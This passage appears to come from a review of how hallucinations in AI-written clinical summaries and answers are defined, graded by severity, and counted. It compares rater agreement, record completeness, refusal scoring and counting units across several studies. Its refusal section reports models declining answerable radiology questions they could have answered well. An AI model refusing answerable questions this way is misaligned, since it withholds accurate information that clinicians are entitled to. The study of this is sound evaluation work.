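An answer can signal which of its statements are inferences. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) defines a hallucination as a faulty statement "presented without qualifying language". Under this definition, "ibuprofen may have contributed" would not be a hallucination, but "ibuprofen caused it" could be. An expert still decides whether the unqualified statement is incoherent, incorrect or unverified, so the result still depends on the rater. *Mapping the Reliability-Readability Gap in the Education of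 Patients*, a study of AI-written patient information, similarly includes "unsupported certainty regarding diagnosis or treatment" in its working definition of hallucination.

The Augnito case shows what goes wrong without such wording. The doctor said only that the patient needed some tests, including one for a bacterium that can cause ulcers. "Likely" peptic ulcer disease would have been a fair inference from the patient's symptoms and his daily ibuprofen. The note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" with no qualification, and the judge that allowed inference accepted the diagnosis. Shah and colleagues' check at Stanford would probably have flagged it, because that check counts changing a probable diagnosis to a definite one as an inaccuracy.

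Drug safety specialists already grade claims that a drug caused a reaction. The Naranjo scale uses ten questions about the timing of the reaction, its symptoms and the published evidence. A score of 9 or more rates the drug as a definite cause, 5 to 8 as probable, 1 to 4 as possible, and 0 or less as doubtful. *Risk factors for and characteristics of community‐ and hospital‐acquired drug‐induced acute kidney injuries* applied the scale to every drug that patients received in hospital in the 48 hours before a kidney injury, and counted a drug as a cause even if it was rated only "possible". A reader who sees only that an injury was "drug-induced" cannot tell whether the drug scored 1 or 9, so an answer should include the grade.

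Qualifying a guess is not enough to justify it. If a definition of hallucination exempts qualified statements, a model could avoid hallucinating by putting "may" in front of every guess. Qualified guesses can also mislead, as with the diagnoses that Liu and colleagues planted in patients' notes as unresolved possibilities.

Showing the evidence for an inference helps more, because the reader can then disagree with it. Wrenn and colleagues make this point about vital signs. A doctor who sees the blood pressure beside the word "stable" can interpret the reading differently. If a summary wrongly lists a drug as given, the reader has no such figures to check.

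For the woman with the infection, a careful answer might read: "Her creatinine rose from 1.0 on Monday to 2.1 on Wednesday, which meets the KDIGO criteria for acute kidney injury, although I found no note that mentions it. The ibuprofen she has taken since Sunday may have contributed, but so may her infection." A grader can check the results and dates against her record and the diagnosis against the guideline. A clinician still has to judge whether "may have contributed" is the right strength, but can see the evidence behind it.

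## The view that errors should be counted by their effect on care

On this view, an error should count according to what it could do to the patient's care. The four views so far differ over which claims to reject, but under all of them every rejected claim counts the same. Suppose one summary of a patient's record names the wrong doctor as the author of a note, and another gives ten times the patient's actual dose of insulin. The record supports neither claim, so each adds one to the count of unsupported claims, although only the insulin error could kill the patient.

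A plain count of errors doesn't show how much they affect care. After ChatEHR launched at Stanford, Shah and colleagues found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Their examples of an inaccuracy include both a wrong lab value and a note attributed to the wrong author, and a manual review during the pilot found that both kinds of error were common. A doctor cannot tell from the average whether a typical summary attributes two notes to the wrong author or gets two lab results wrong.

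### Errors in answers about breast cancer

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) graded the severity of errors in answers to questions about real patients. They tested 14 open models on 1,664 questions about 183 people who had been screened or treated for breast cancer in one Finnish region. Each patient had up to 21 standard questions, such as which breast had the tumour and whether the patient had drug treatment before surgery. The regional authority had narrowed each record to material relevant to breast cancer, and the models read all of that material. They answered with a word or a number, guided by a list of options that included "Unknown". A program marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer and no wrong option.

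The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 95.3%, which left 78 answers marked wrong. A medical oncologist then reviewed those 78 against the records without seeing the reference answers.

| Oncologist's verdict | Definition | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accurately reflects the record, with no clinically relevant error | 15 |
| Clinically insignificant error | Unlikely to affect clinical judgement or patient care | 15 |
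| Clinically significant error | Could influence diagnostic reasoning, treatment decisions or patient management | 48 |

So almost a fifth of the answers marked wrong were right, and 2.9% of all the answers contained a clinically significant error. The same oncologist had written the reference answers, so in those 15 cases either the program had misjudged the model's answer or the oncologist had changed their mind. A change of mind is quite possible, because when the oncologist labelled 1,927 questions a second time after two months, 12.6% of the labels were different. The researchers kept only the questions that the oncologist had answered the same way twice. Nobody reviewed the 1,586 answers that the program had marked correct, so the review could only reduce the number of errors.

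Counting only significant errors did not lower the total much here, because 48 of the 63 remaining errors (76%) were significant. The questions were about things that guide cancer treatment, so most wrong answers would matter. A long summary can contain more mistakes that nobody will act on.

Saukkoriipi and colleagues also asked the model every question in a second wording. In 38 cases, the program marked one answer correct and the other wrong. The oncologist found no error in three of these pairs, an insignificant error in 19 and a significant one in 16. Rewording the questions would therefore have exposed at most 16 of the 48 significant errors, since the model got the others wrong both times.

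### Major and minor errors in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, graded many more errors, but in clinical notes rather than in answers to questions about a record. GPT-4 wrote the notes from transcripts, mostly of mock primary care consultations. The researchers ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, changing the prompt or the procedure between them.

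Two doctors from a group of fifty checked each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors labelled a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. Either error was *major* if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management "if left uncorrected", and *minor* otherwise.

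| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Grading only the hallucinations would have missed most of the errors that could change a patient's care.

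Newer models show a similar pattern in other tasks. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI advice on 100 cases adapted from primary care doctors' real requests for a specialist's opinion. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward round records for poisoning patients written by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and physicians. All three fabricated something about once in every four records, but the two models omitted more than twice as much as the physicians.

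The 1.47% is an average over 18 set-ups. The best prompts did much better than this, but some set-ups worked badly. In one, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and wrote the note from that list. Its 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and 25 of those 54 were major. The whole research team worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts.

Asgari and colleagues then estimated the risk from the major errors with a method adapted from the regulation of medical devices. It combines two ratings:

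- **Likelihood** has five levels, from "very low" (under 1%) through "medium" (10% to 60%) to "very high" (over 90%).
- **Consequence** also has five levels, from "minor" to "catastrophic". The same injury ranks one level higher if it affects several patients, so one death is "major" and several deaths are "catastrophic".

This method suits a device that fails in predictable ways. It works less well with 25 notes per experiment, because an error that occurs once has a measured rate of 4%. A potentially fatal error that occurs in one note in a thousand would probably not appear in the sample.

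### Two scales of harm

When ChatEHR's AI judge rates harm, it has to choose the greatest harm that a summary could cause if a clinician used it unedited.

| Level | Harm | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No clinically meaningful error that would affect care |
| 2 | Mild | Minimal symptoms or loss of function, or only extra treatment, monitoring or time in hospital |
| 3 | Moderate | An injury that affects function or quality of life, but is not severe |
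| 4 | Severe | An injury that interferes substantially with function or quality of life |
| 5 | Death | The errors could lead to the patient's death |

Because the scale rates the worst possible outcome, a dozen trivial errors cannot add up to a dangerous rating, but a summary with one potentially fatal error gets the same rating as a summary with five. The judge must also choose level 1 whenever the list of unsupported facts is empty, so a summary whose only mistake was leaving out a patient's warfarin would be rated harmless. Shah and colleagues report the number of unsupported claims but not how many summaries received each of the five ratings, so their results do not show how serious the errors were.

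In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarize one doctor's note from each of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. The version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of the summaries, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%. An emergency physician scored each error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), and the average score was 0.57.

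Many of the hallucinations were mild. In several, GPT-4 added instructions about follow-up or when to return to the emergency department. These were often appropriate for the patient but were not in the doctor's note. A strict count therefore makes the same summaries look much worse than a harm score does.

The average is too reassuring, however. It treats the steps of the scale as equal, so seven errors that might each cause some inconvenience add up to the same total as one that might kill the patient. It also hides the worst error, which the physician scored 6: GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably because of a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. The published averages and error counts imply a total of about 20 points for the 48 hallucinations, so this one error contributed almost a third.

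### Who reads the answer

Severity is harder to judge than support because it depends on what happens after someone reads the answer. The wrong author in the opening example would not matter to a nurse looking up a dose. But if a summary attributes a medical student's suggestion to a cardiologist, the next doctor may act on it. The wrong insulin dose might do no harm if a pharmacist compares it with the prescription, but a patient reading the same answer at home has no pharmacist to catch the mistake.

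Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that the reader corrects nothing. Asgari and colleagues graded errors as if they would stay in the note, and ChatEHR's judge assumes that no one edits the summary. This makes systems easier to compare, but it measures potential harm, which may differ greatly from the harm patients suffer.

Readers change a model's answer when they use it, sometimes for the worse. Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write management plans, some of them with help from GPT-5.4. The physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had made, and they would have scored higher if they had included them all. An omission in the final plan could therefore come from the model or the physician, and a score for the model's answer alone cannot be used to predict which recommendations will reach the patient.

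Rating the likelihood of harm separately from its extent makes the assumptions easier to see. Physicians did this in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, which covers AI recommendations about breathing support. Of 11 cases with errors, they judged harm to be unlikely in seven, moderately likely in three and highly likely in one. They thought the harm could be severe or fatal in two cases. Someone who disagreed about how carefully doctors read such recommendations could change the likelihood ratings without changing the extent ratings.

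### Whether raters agree about harm

People rate severity differently even when they work from the same assumptions. Williams and colleagues adapted a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Korean nurses rated patient safety incidents on a version of that agency's scale, and their agreement on the degree of harm had a kappa of only 0.21. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, reviewers of AI answers about bone stress injuries agreed less on harm than on any other quality they rated.

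Reviewers can agree on most cases and still disagree about which ones involved harm. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, GPs reviewed prisoners' medical notes and agreed 92.9% of the time about whether avoidable harm had occurred, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.12. This can happen when harm is rare, because reviewers then agree on most cases by finding no harm in them.

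Raters have agreed more closely in other studies. In *Getting the whole story*, two researchers who graded harm in patients' complaints reached a weighted kappa of 0.63. Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate every possible recommendation on a nine-point scale, and their ratings fell within three adjacent points for 95.5% of the recommendations they considered appropriate or inappropriate. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians called it severe. These results suggest that clear definitions and several raters help raters agree, although requiring unanimity will leave out some errors that two physicians considered severe.

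Williams and colleagues relied on one physician for the harm scores, and some are debatable. Only three errors scored 4 or more: the supposed stroke, an omitted stroke alert and an omitted eye pressure reading. The physician must therefore have given 3 or less to a summary that left out a concern about a Tylenol (paracetamol) overdose, which can destroy the liver. The low score may be right, since the patient had already seen a doctor and gone home. Another physician might have scored it much higher, but we can't tell how much physicians would disagree from one rater's scores.

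AI judges have similar difficulties. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compares GPT-4o's ratings of chatbot conversations with those of clinicians. In the most common disagreement, GPT-4o rated the potential for harm as high where a clinician rated the conversation as best practice. Across all 1,350 pairs of ratings, though, GPT-4o missed a high potential for harm slightly more often (61 times) than it wrongly reported one (53 times).

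### Harmless inventions

Ignoring minor errors also loses evidence about the system. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes that Williams and colleagues used, and the process sometimes removed medical words too. GPT-4 filled in the missing text 15 times. In one summary it wrote "headache", which could easily be harmless, but it produced the false stroke diagnosis in the same way. A reviewer who ignored "headache" because it did no harm would have missed a sign that GPT-4 was filling gaps with guesses.

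Those gaps would not exist in an ordinary hospital record, so the 42% probably overstates how often GPT-4 would hallucinate in normal use. But ordinary records have other gaps, such as an illegible scan or a missing discharge letter.

Minor errors are also more common, which matters in a small test. Asgari and colleagues' two best experiments had one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes, and a difference of one error is too small to justify choosing one over the other.

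### Reporting severity beside a full count

Researchers can report every unsupported claim and also show how many were serious, as Asgari and colleagues did. The example below, with invented numbers, shows why both figures are useful. Two systems each make 200 claims about the same patients, and a major error counts as much as five minor ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 10 | 4 |
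| Major errors | 1 | 3 |
| All errors | 11 (5.5%) | 7 (3.5%) |
| Weighted score | 10 + 5 × 1 = 15 | 4 + 5 × 3 = 19 |

System B has fewer errors, but System A has the better (lower) weighted score. The result depends on the weight. If a major error counts as much as *w* minor ones, System A does better when

$$10 + w < 4 + 3w, \quad \text{that is, when } w > 3$$

Someone who thinks a major error is only twice as bad as a minor one should prefer System B. No weight is obviously correct, and researchers generally have to choose one by judgement. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a score for risky language in medical advice, such as instructions about treatment. Its weights were chosen manually to show relative severity, not to estimate actual harm.

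Chance could also explain the difference in major errors. Even if the two systems were equally prone to them, four such errors would split three to one, or more unevenly, over 60% of the time. A weighted score multiplies that chance difference by five.

Omissions can change the ranking again. In Asgari and colleagues' best two experiments, one prompt produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions, while the other produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. A hospital's staff can use the separate counts, which they could not recover from a single weighted score, to decide how much each type of error matters where they work.

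## Whether the record can be taken as complete and true

Checking an answer against a patient's record means treating the record, or the part the checker has read, as the truth about the patient. Few people who work in hospitals would assume this, because doctors learn things at the bedside that never reach the chart, and charts keep entries that stopped being true years ago. The five views differ partly in how they deal with this missing and outdated information.

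### What doctors add

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) checked doctors' own writing as if a model had produced it. They used the discharge instructions in MIMIC-IV, which are short summaries for patients going home. To save annotators from reading whole charts, the researchers had them check each summary against only the "Brief Hospital Course" from the same patient's notes, and sampled only cases in which that section was no longer than 4,000 characters.

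Two sixth-year medical students labelled 100 of these summaries and 100 written by models. The model summaries came from five set-ups of Llama 2 and GPT-4, each of which summarised the same 20 hospital stays. The students worked separately and then agreed on the final labels.

Annotators marked the shortest stretch of text that had to change to make the statement correct. Everything needed support from the hospital course except general medical knowledge and advice, such as "Please take your medications as prescribed."

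| Label | Doctors' summaries | Models' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 52 | 27 |
| Unsupported procedure | 19 | 4 |
| Unsupported medication | 34 | 10 |
| Unsupported time | 35 | 2 |
| Unsupported location | 29 | 12 |
| Unsupported number | 7 | 3 |
| Unsupported name | 18 | 5 |
| Unsupported word (fits none of the above) | 76 | 44 |
| Unsupported, other | 1 | 0 |
| Contradicts the hospital course | 15 | 7 |
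| Contradicts medical knowledge | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **286** | **114** |

Hegselmann and colleagues count all of these as hallucinations, which gives 2.9 per summary for the doctors and 1.1 for the models. But they explain that the doctors' additions are usually not errors, since a doctor may have known something that nobody wrote down, read it in another part of the chart, or changed the plan just before the patient left. They acknowledge that using such a narrow source probably inflated the doctors' count. The row for times illustrates this, because a doctor who tells a patient to wear a sling for six weeks may be deciding the period while writing that instruction, so no earlier note would contain it.

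The figure for contradictions is probably too low, because the guidelines classify some contradictions by topic instead. One of their examples of an unsupported condition is a summary that says an ultrasound showed no blood clots when the scan had found one.

Models can learn from doctors to add facts that the source doesn't support. When Hegselmann and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the 100 summaries written by doctors, it produced 2.6 hallucinations per summary, almost as many as the doctors. After they removed the unsupported facts from the training summaries, it produced 1.55 and left out about as many key facts as before. In one example, the model trained on the original summaries told a patient to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 mg twice a day, although the source gave no such dose. A doctor who writes a dose that isn't in the source has normally chosen it for the patient,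 but the model's dose didn't reflect any such decision.

Chung and colleagues use the term *information asymmetry* for cases where the writer has information that the checker lacks. Their VeriFact dataset pairs clinician-written and AI-written accounts of the same hospital stays. Its records, from MIMIC-III, contain intensive care notes and heart and imaging reports, but no notes from ordinary wards or outpatient clinics. The clinicians who wrote the original accounts could read the missing notes and talk to the patient, while Llama 3.1 wrote its accounts only from notes that the checker could also search.

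VeriFact did worse on the clinicians' accounts. With the two negative labels merged, its best agreement with the human reference labels was 79.2% on atomic claims from those accounts, compared with 89.3% on atomic claims from the AI-written ones. Chung and colleagues similarly expect that when a clinician edits an AI draft to include what the patient has just told her, the note will become more complete but its support rate will fall.

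### When support and truth come apart

A check can reject a true claim or accept a false one. The table gives four situations a checker might face when someone asks whether a woman takes a blood thinner.

| Situation | What happened | Claim | True? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the record | Another hospital prescribed apixaban last week and has not sent its letter | She takes apixaban | Yes | Unsupported |
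| Present but not retrieved | A three-year-old letter prescribes apixaban for life, but the search misses it | She takes apixaban | Yes | Unsupported, by mistake |
| Present but outdated | Her medication list still includes warfarin, which her cardiologist stopped in March | She takes warfarin | No | Supported by the list, contradicted by the cardiologist's letter |
| Present but wrong | A nurse entered another patient's apixaban in her chart | She takes apixaban | No | Supported |

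New patients' records are often incomplete. Chung and colleagues warn that if nobody has imported a patient's old records, VeriFact will label much of an accurate text as Not Addressed. They also warn that staff copy outdated statements into new notes. Correcting the latest note leaves the older copies in the record, where a search can still find them. Scout's answers at Duke have also included outdated facts.

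An outdated entry is easier to catch than a wrong one, because a later note may contradict it. If the nurse's mistake is the only mention of apixaban in the chart, reading the rest of the chart won't reveal the error.

### Answers that repeat a bad entry

If a patient does not take warfarin but her medication list includes it, the answer "She takes warfarin" is faithful to the list but false. Each view of what counts as grounded treats this answer differently, and the grade depends heavily on what the grader has read.

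| View | Outdated warfarin | Another patient's apixaban |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the record supports | Passes unless the check finds the March letter | Passes |
| The right evidence | Loses marks if annotators chose the letter as the evidence, not the list | Passes if annotators trusted the entry |
| An expert's answer | Fails if the expert read the letter | Passes unless the expert noticed the mix-up |
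| Sound inference and knowledge | Fails if the grader knows about the letter | Probably passes, since the drug is medically plausible |
| Effect on care | Could be serious, if the grader spots it | Could be serious, but the grader may never learn that it is false |

If a record wrongly lists the blood thinner apixaban, the error could delay an urgent operation, but grading by harm would not catch it. ChatEHR's judge rates harm only for facts that have already failed the check against the record, and an answer that repeats the false apixaban entry would pass that check.

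VeriFact's instructions also make conflicting entries hard to judge, because the judge must treat the retrieved facts as correct, and the list and the letter cannot both be correct about what she takes now. Chung and colleagues noticed that ranking facts by relevance can put old information above new. They tried listing the facts by date instead, but neither order was clearly better overall.

Whether the model should lose marks for repeating the nurse's wrong entry depends on the purpose of the test. Repeating it is correct if researchers want to know how well a model reads, but it is as dangerous as a made-up answer if a hospital wants to know whether its staff can act on what the model tells them. The diagnoses that Liu and colleagues planted in notes were wrong entries of this kind.

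More careful wording can help with both purposes. "Her medication list, last updated in January, includes warfarin" is true whether or not she still takes it, and the date gives the reader a reason to check. But a model that has read the March letter should answer that she stopped taking warfarin in March.

### How much the checker reads

The second situation, where the evidence exists but the search misses it, measurably affects verdicts. Chung and colleagues ran VeriFact on the same text several times, changing only the number of facts it retrieved for each claim. The table shows how often its verdicts matched the human reference labels when it used the most elaborate search method and listed the facts by date.

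| Facts retrieved | AI-written, atomic claims | AI-written, sentences | Clinician-written, atomic claims | Clinician-written, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9% | 70.4% | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 77.3% | 83.5% | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| 25 | 85.3% | 91.6% | 63.2% | 65.0% |
| 50 | 88.8% | 92.1% | 64.9% | 64.4% |

Most claims kept the same label throughout, but many changed, more often than not to the label the clinicians had chosen. Most claims in the AI-written accounts are supported, so when the judge had only five facts, it was probably rejecting many of them because the supporting entry was further down the list. A hospital could therefore lower its reported rate of unsupported claims by retrieving more of the record, without changing the model that writes the text, and here the lower rate would be more accurate.

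Extra facts helped much less with the clinicians' accounts, and agreement on their sentences fell slightly when the number of facts rose from 25 to 50. We would expect this if the supporting information was never in the dataset.

When VeriFact searched only the current hospital stay, its agreement on atomic claims from the AI-written accounts fell from 88.8% to 83.6%. This is surprising, because Llama had written those accounts from the current stay alone. The experiment doesn't show why agreement fell, but older notes may have stated the same facts more clearly.

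Repeated facts also take up places on the list. VeriFact removes exact duplicates, but in the cholangitis case it kept both "The patient was intubated for the procedure" and the same sentence with "procedures". If a chart is full of copied notes, a list of 50 facts may contain far fewer distinct pieces of information.

### Claims that something is missing

A single line in a chart can show that a patient takes apixaban. It can also disprove the claim that her record does not mention the drug, but confirming that claim requires checking the whole record.

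One of Llama 4's lowest-scoring answers on ArchEHR-QA included a false claim of this kind, that there was "no specific order mentioned" for taking the prescribed medications. Soni and Demner-Fushman found that the note clearly included instructions for a dexamethasone taper, in which the patient takes gradually smaller doses of a steroid. They could catch this easily because the note excerpts average only 381 words. The same check could take hours with the hundreds of notes that BRIE has for a typical patient.

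Another problem is that the excerpts leave out parts of the full note, so a model could correctly report that an excerpt doesn't mention something that the full note does.

Automated checks can also penalise true statements that something is absent from the record. If an answer states that the record mentions no blood thinner, VeriFact would search for related facts and might find none. Under its rules, the statement would then count as Not Addressed, which lowers the support rate. ArchEHR-QA's citation score has a similar problem, because the record contains no sentence to cite for something it doesn't mention.

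*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a related problem with AI judges that look for omissions in clinical notes. It hypothesizes that the question "is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. It proposes giving the judge something specific to check, for example by first listing the individual facts from the consultation.

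The same approach could make claims of absence easier to check. If the answer is "I found no blood thinner in her current medication list or in any note since January", the reader can see which records the model searched. A checker can verify the claim without reading the whole chart, and a clinician who remembers an older prescription will know to search further back.

### "Not enough information"

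In *DOSSIER*, Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues (2024) built a checker that can leave a claim undecided. It checks claims against the tables in a record, such as vital signs, test results and drugs given, but not against written notes. A language model, which never receives the patient's data, translates a claim into a database query, and software then runs the query on the patient's tables. The query can also use a database of medical knowledge, so "blood thinner" will match warfarin.

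DOSSIER answers True, False or Not Enough Information. For each claim, the model sets a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* on the number of matching rows, and a verdict *p* (True or False) to return if the number falls within them. If the query finds *n* rows, then

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{Not Enough Information} & \text{if } n = 0 \\ p & \text{if } n > 0 \text{ and } l \leq n \leq u \\ \text{the opposite of } p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

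Staff may have done something without recording it, so an empty result does not count as False. Three claims about a vasodilator, a drug that widens the blood vessels, illustrate the effect of this rule.

| Claim | No rows | One row | Two rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was given a vasodilator | Not Enough Information | True | True |
| She was given a vasodilator at least twice | Not Enough Information | False | True |
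| She was not given a vasodilator | Not Enough Information | False | False |

DOSSIER can therefore never confirm that a patient did *not* receive a drug. This is reasonable if doses often go unrecorded, but DOSSIER handles the second claim inconsistently. When the table records one dose, the verdict is False, as if the table were complete, even though staff could have forgotten to record a second dose as easily as a first.

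DOSSIER also returns Not Enough Information whenever its query doesn't run, so a clinician can't tell from the label alone whether the record lacks the information or the software failed.

Zhang and colleagues used templates to generate 4,250 claims about 100 hospital admissions and tested the system on them. The correct verdict was Not Enough Information for half of the claims, True for 40% and False for 10%. The best version, which used Anthropic's Claude 2, was right 78.6% of the time. An older model that almost always returned Not Enough Information was right 54.6% of the time, more often than any of the four models that read the patient's data directly.

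Because a system can raise its overall accuracy by rarely deciding, Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the claims it labeled True or False. They regard an answer of Not Enough Information as handing the question to a clinician, which takes time but is less likely to mislead anyone. On the hardest claims, the best version answered True or False 28.7% of the time and was right in 85.1% of those cases. However, it gave the correct verdict on only about half of the claims that the tables could settle, mostly because it declined to decide.

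### Scoring a refusal

Newer tests of whether models decline unanswerable questions define "unanswerable" in several ways. *SCARE* (2025), a benchmark for systems that query hospital databases, has three kinds of unanswerable question: small talk, requests that a query cannot fulfil (such as a prediction), and questions about information for which the database has no column. Three computer science graduate students agreed closely on which questions belonged in each category, with a kappa of about 0.88. They didn't need medical training because they could check the list of columns, which is a different task from deciding whether hundreds of notes contain no mention of a patient's smoking.

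*M3* (2025) reports a test of 100 unanswerable questions in which any response except a refusal counted as an error. In 15 cases, the model replied with general medical information, such as the side effects of the anaesthetic propofol. The paper acknowledges that these replies may be reasonable. A grader who allows sound medical knowledge might pass them, as long as they were not presented as describing a patient.

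How much of the record a model reads also affects whether it declines to answer. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) includes 1,500 questions about facts not stated in the patient's history, so the right answer is always "insufficient information". The table shows how often each model gave that answer.

| Model | No patient information | Latest visit only | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 35.5% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
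| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.0% | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 20.4% | 92.6% | 74.7% |

All four models declined to answer less often when given the full history than when given the latest visit alone. A longer history probably contains more material that looks like an answer. Reading more of the record helped VeriFact's judge check claims, but it made these models more likely to answer when they should have declined.

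*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) found a similar pattern but also measured how declining to answer affects accuracy on answerable questions. Averaged over four models, accuracy on unanswerable questions was 14.8% when the models read the full history and 33.5% when they read only passages similar in meaning to the question. But the second method scored only 50.2% on answerable questions. A hybrid method scored 63.1% on answerable questions and 30.9% on unanswerable ones, which is better for most purposes.

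A test with only unanswerable questions cannot show whether a model also declines answerable ones, because a model that always declined would get full marks. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) measured this directly. Adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt led 13 models to decline a total of 272 answerable questions that they had previously answered. Their earlier answers to those questions had an average F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the questions they continued to answer, so the models were giving up many good answers.

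A mistaken refusal is also a false claim about the record, much like Llama 4's answer about the medications. EHRNoteQA's graders would score it 0. A support rate would not reflect the error, because a refusal contains no claims about the patient for the checker to count.

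## How the unit of counting changes the reported rate

Researchers can agree on which statements are unsupported and still publish very different error rates, because they use different denominators. Some report the percentage of claims with errors, and others the percentage of sentences or whole answers. Some report the average number of errors per answer instead of a percentage.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five about each of two patients. Each answer has five sentences with four claims each, so there are 200 claims, and six of them are unsupported. The table compares two ways those six unsupported claims could be distributed.

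| Measure | All six in one answer | One in each of six answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are unsupported | 3% | 3% |
| Errors per answer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sentences with an error | 4% to 10% | 12% |
| Answers with an error | 10% | 60% |
| Patients with an error in any answer | 50% | 100% |

A clinician who reads one answer probably cares most about the share of answers that contain an error. If all the errors are in one answer, nine times out of ten the answer she reads will have none. If they are scattered, most answers contain an error, but she can't tell this from the 3% rate.

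If every claim had the same independent chance *p* of being unsupported, the share of answers with at least one error, for answers of *n* claims, would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each claim has a 3% chance of being unsupported, independent of the others, then 46% of answers with 20 claims will contain at least one unsupported claim. A much lower share in real data means that the errors cluster in a few answers.

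The share of patients with at least one wrong answer depends on how many questions are asked about each patient. EHRNoteQA has one question per patient, so its rates per answer and per patient are the same. BRIE has 508 questions about 68 patients, or roughly seven each. If 10% of its answers were wrong and the errors fell at random, about half of the patients would have at least one wrong answer.

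### Two rates for the same nursing notes

A study from a hospital in Taiwan shows that two rates for the same text can differ widely. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* describes a system in which speech recognition software transcribes nurses' dictation and GPT-4o sorts the transcript into a structured note (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the team of the same names that competed in ArchEHR-QA).

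GPT-4o measured hallucination by splitting each of 327 notes into claims and checking them against a human transcript of the recording. Any claim the transcript did not support counted as a hallucination. The study did not use patient records, so its results do not show how well a model answers from them. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| What GPT-4o worked from | Mean hallucination rate | Notes with a hallucination | Mean rate in those notes |
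|---|---|---|---|
| Human transcript | 2.35% | 28 (8.56%) | 27% |
| Speech recognition trained on nurses' speech | 2.51% | 26 (7.95%) | 32% |
| Speech recognition without that training | 8.98% | 65 (20%) | 45% |

With the human transcripts, the hallucination rate was 2.35% or 8.56%, depending on the unit. Most notes had no errors, but in those that did, about a quarter of the content was unsupported on average. The notes were short. The dictation averaged 37 Chinese characters, four English words and a few numbers, so one unsupported claim could easily make up a quarter of a note.

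Changing the unit also reverses the order of the first two rows. Human transcripts had a lower mean rate, but the trained speech recognition had fewer affected notes. Someone could therefore favor either input by choosing the unit, although the gap of two notes is far too small to show that either is better.

The unit behind the 2.35% is slightly uncertain. The methods section describes the figure as a share of claims, but a note under the results table describes it as a share of tokens, which would give long claims more weight. It is more likely a share of claims, because the scoring tool splits text into claims.

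### From sentences to claims

Splitting text more finely increases the denominator. Chung and colleagues got 9,108 atomic claims but only 4,182 sentences from the same summaries. The number of errors usually grows too, but more slowly, because most of the extra claims are correct.

In the cholangitis summary, three of the 30 claims (10%) failed VeriFact's check. The claims about cardiomyopathy and vomiting are both in the first sentence, and the claim about the reason for intubation is in the third, so two of the six sentences (33%) contain an error. A hospital that counted summaries would record one bad summary out of one (100%).

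A sentence rate also depends on how the judge treats a sentence that is mostly right. The opening sentence of that summary contains nine claims, seven of them supported. Under VeriFact's rules, a partly supported sentence fails, but a more lenient judge might pass it, which would halve the sentence rate.

Larger units can make a whole category of error disappear from the results. In the set-up that Chung and colleagues examined most closely, VeriFact labeled no sentences from the AI-written summaries as Not Addressed, probably because a long sentence nearly always includes something that the record covers. The vomiting was Not Addressed as a separate claim, but as part of the opening sentence it would help make that sentence Not Supported.

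The choice between sentences and claims can also change a comparison between AI and clinicians. The median AI-written summary had 28 claims in eight sentences, and the median clinician's summary had 49 claims in 24 sentences. Suppose each contained one error:

| Unit | AI-written summary | Clinician's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Sentences | 12.5% | 4.2% |

The AI's error rate is less than twice the clinician's per claim, but three times as high per sentence. The AI put more claims in each sentence, so each error caused a larger share of its sentences to be counted as wrong.

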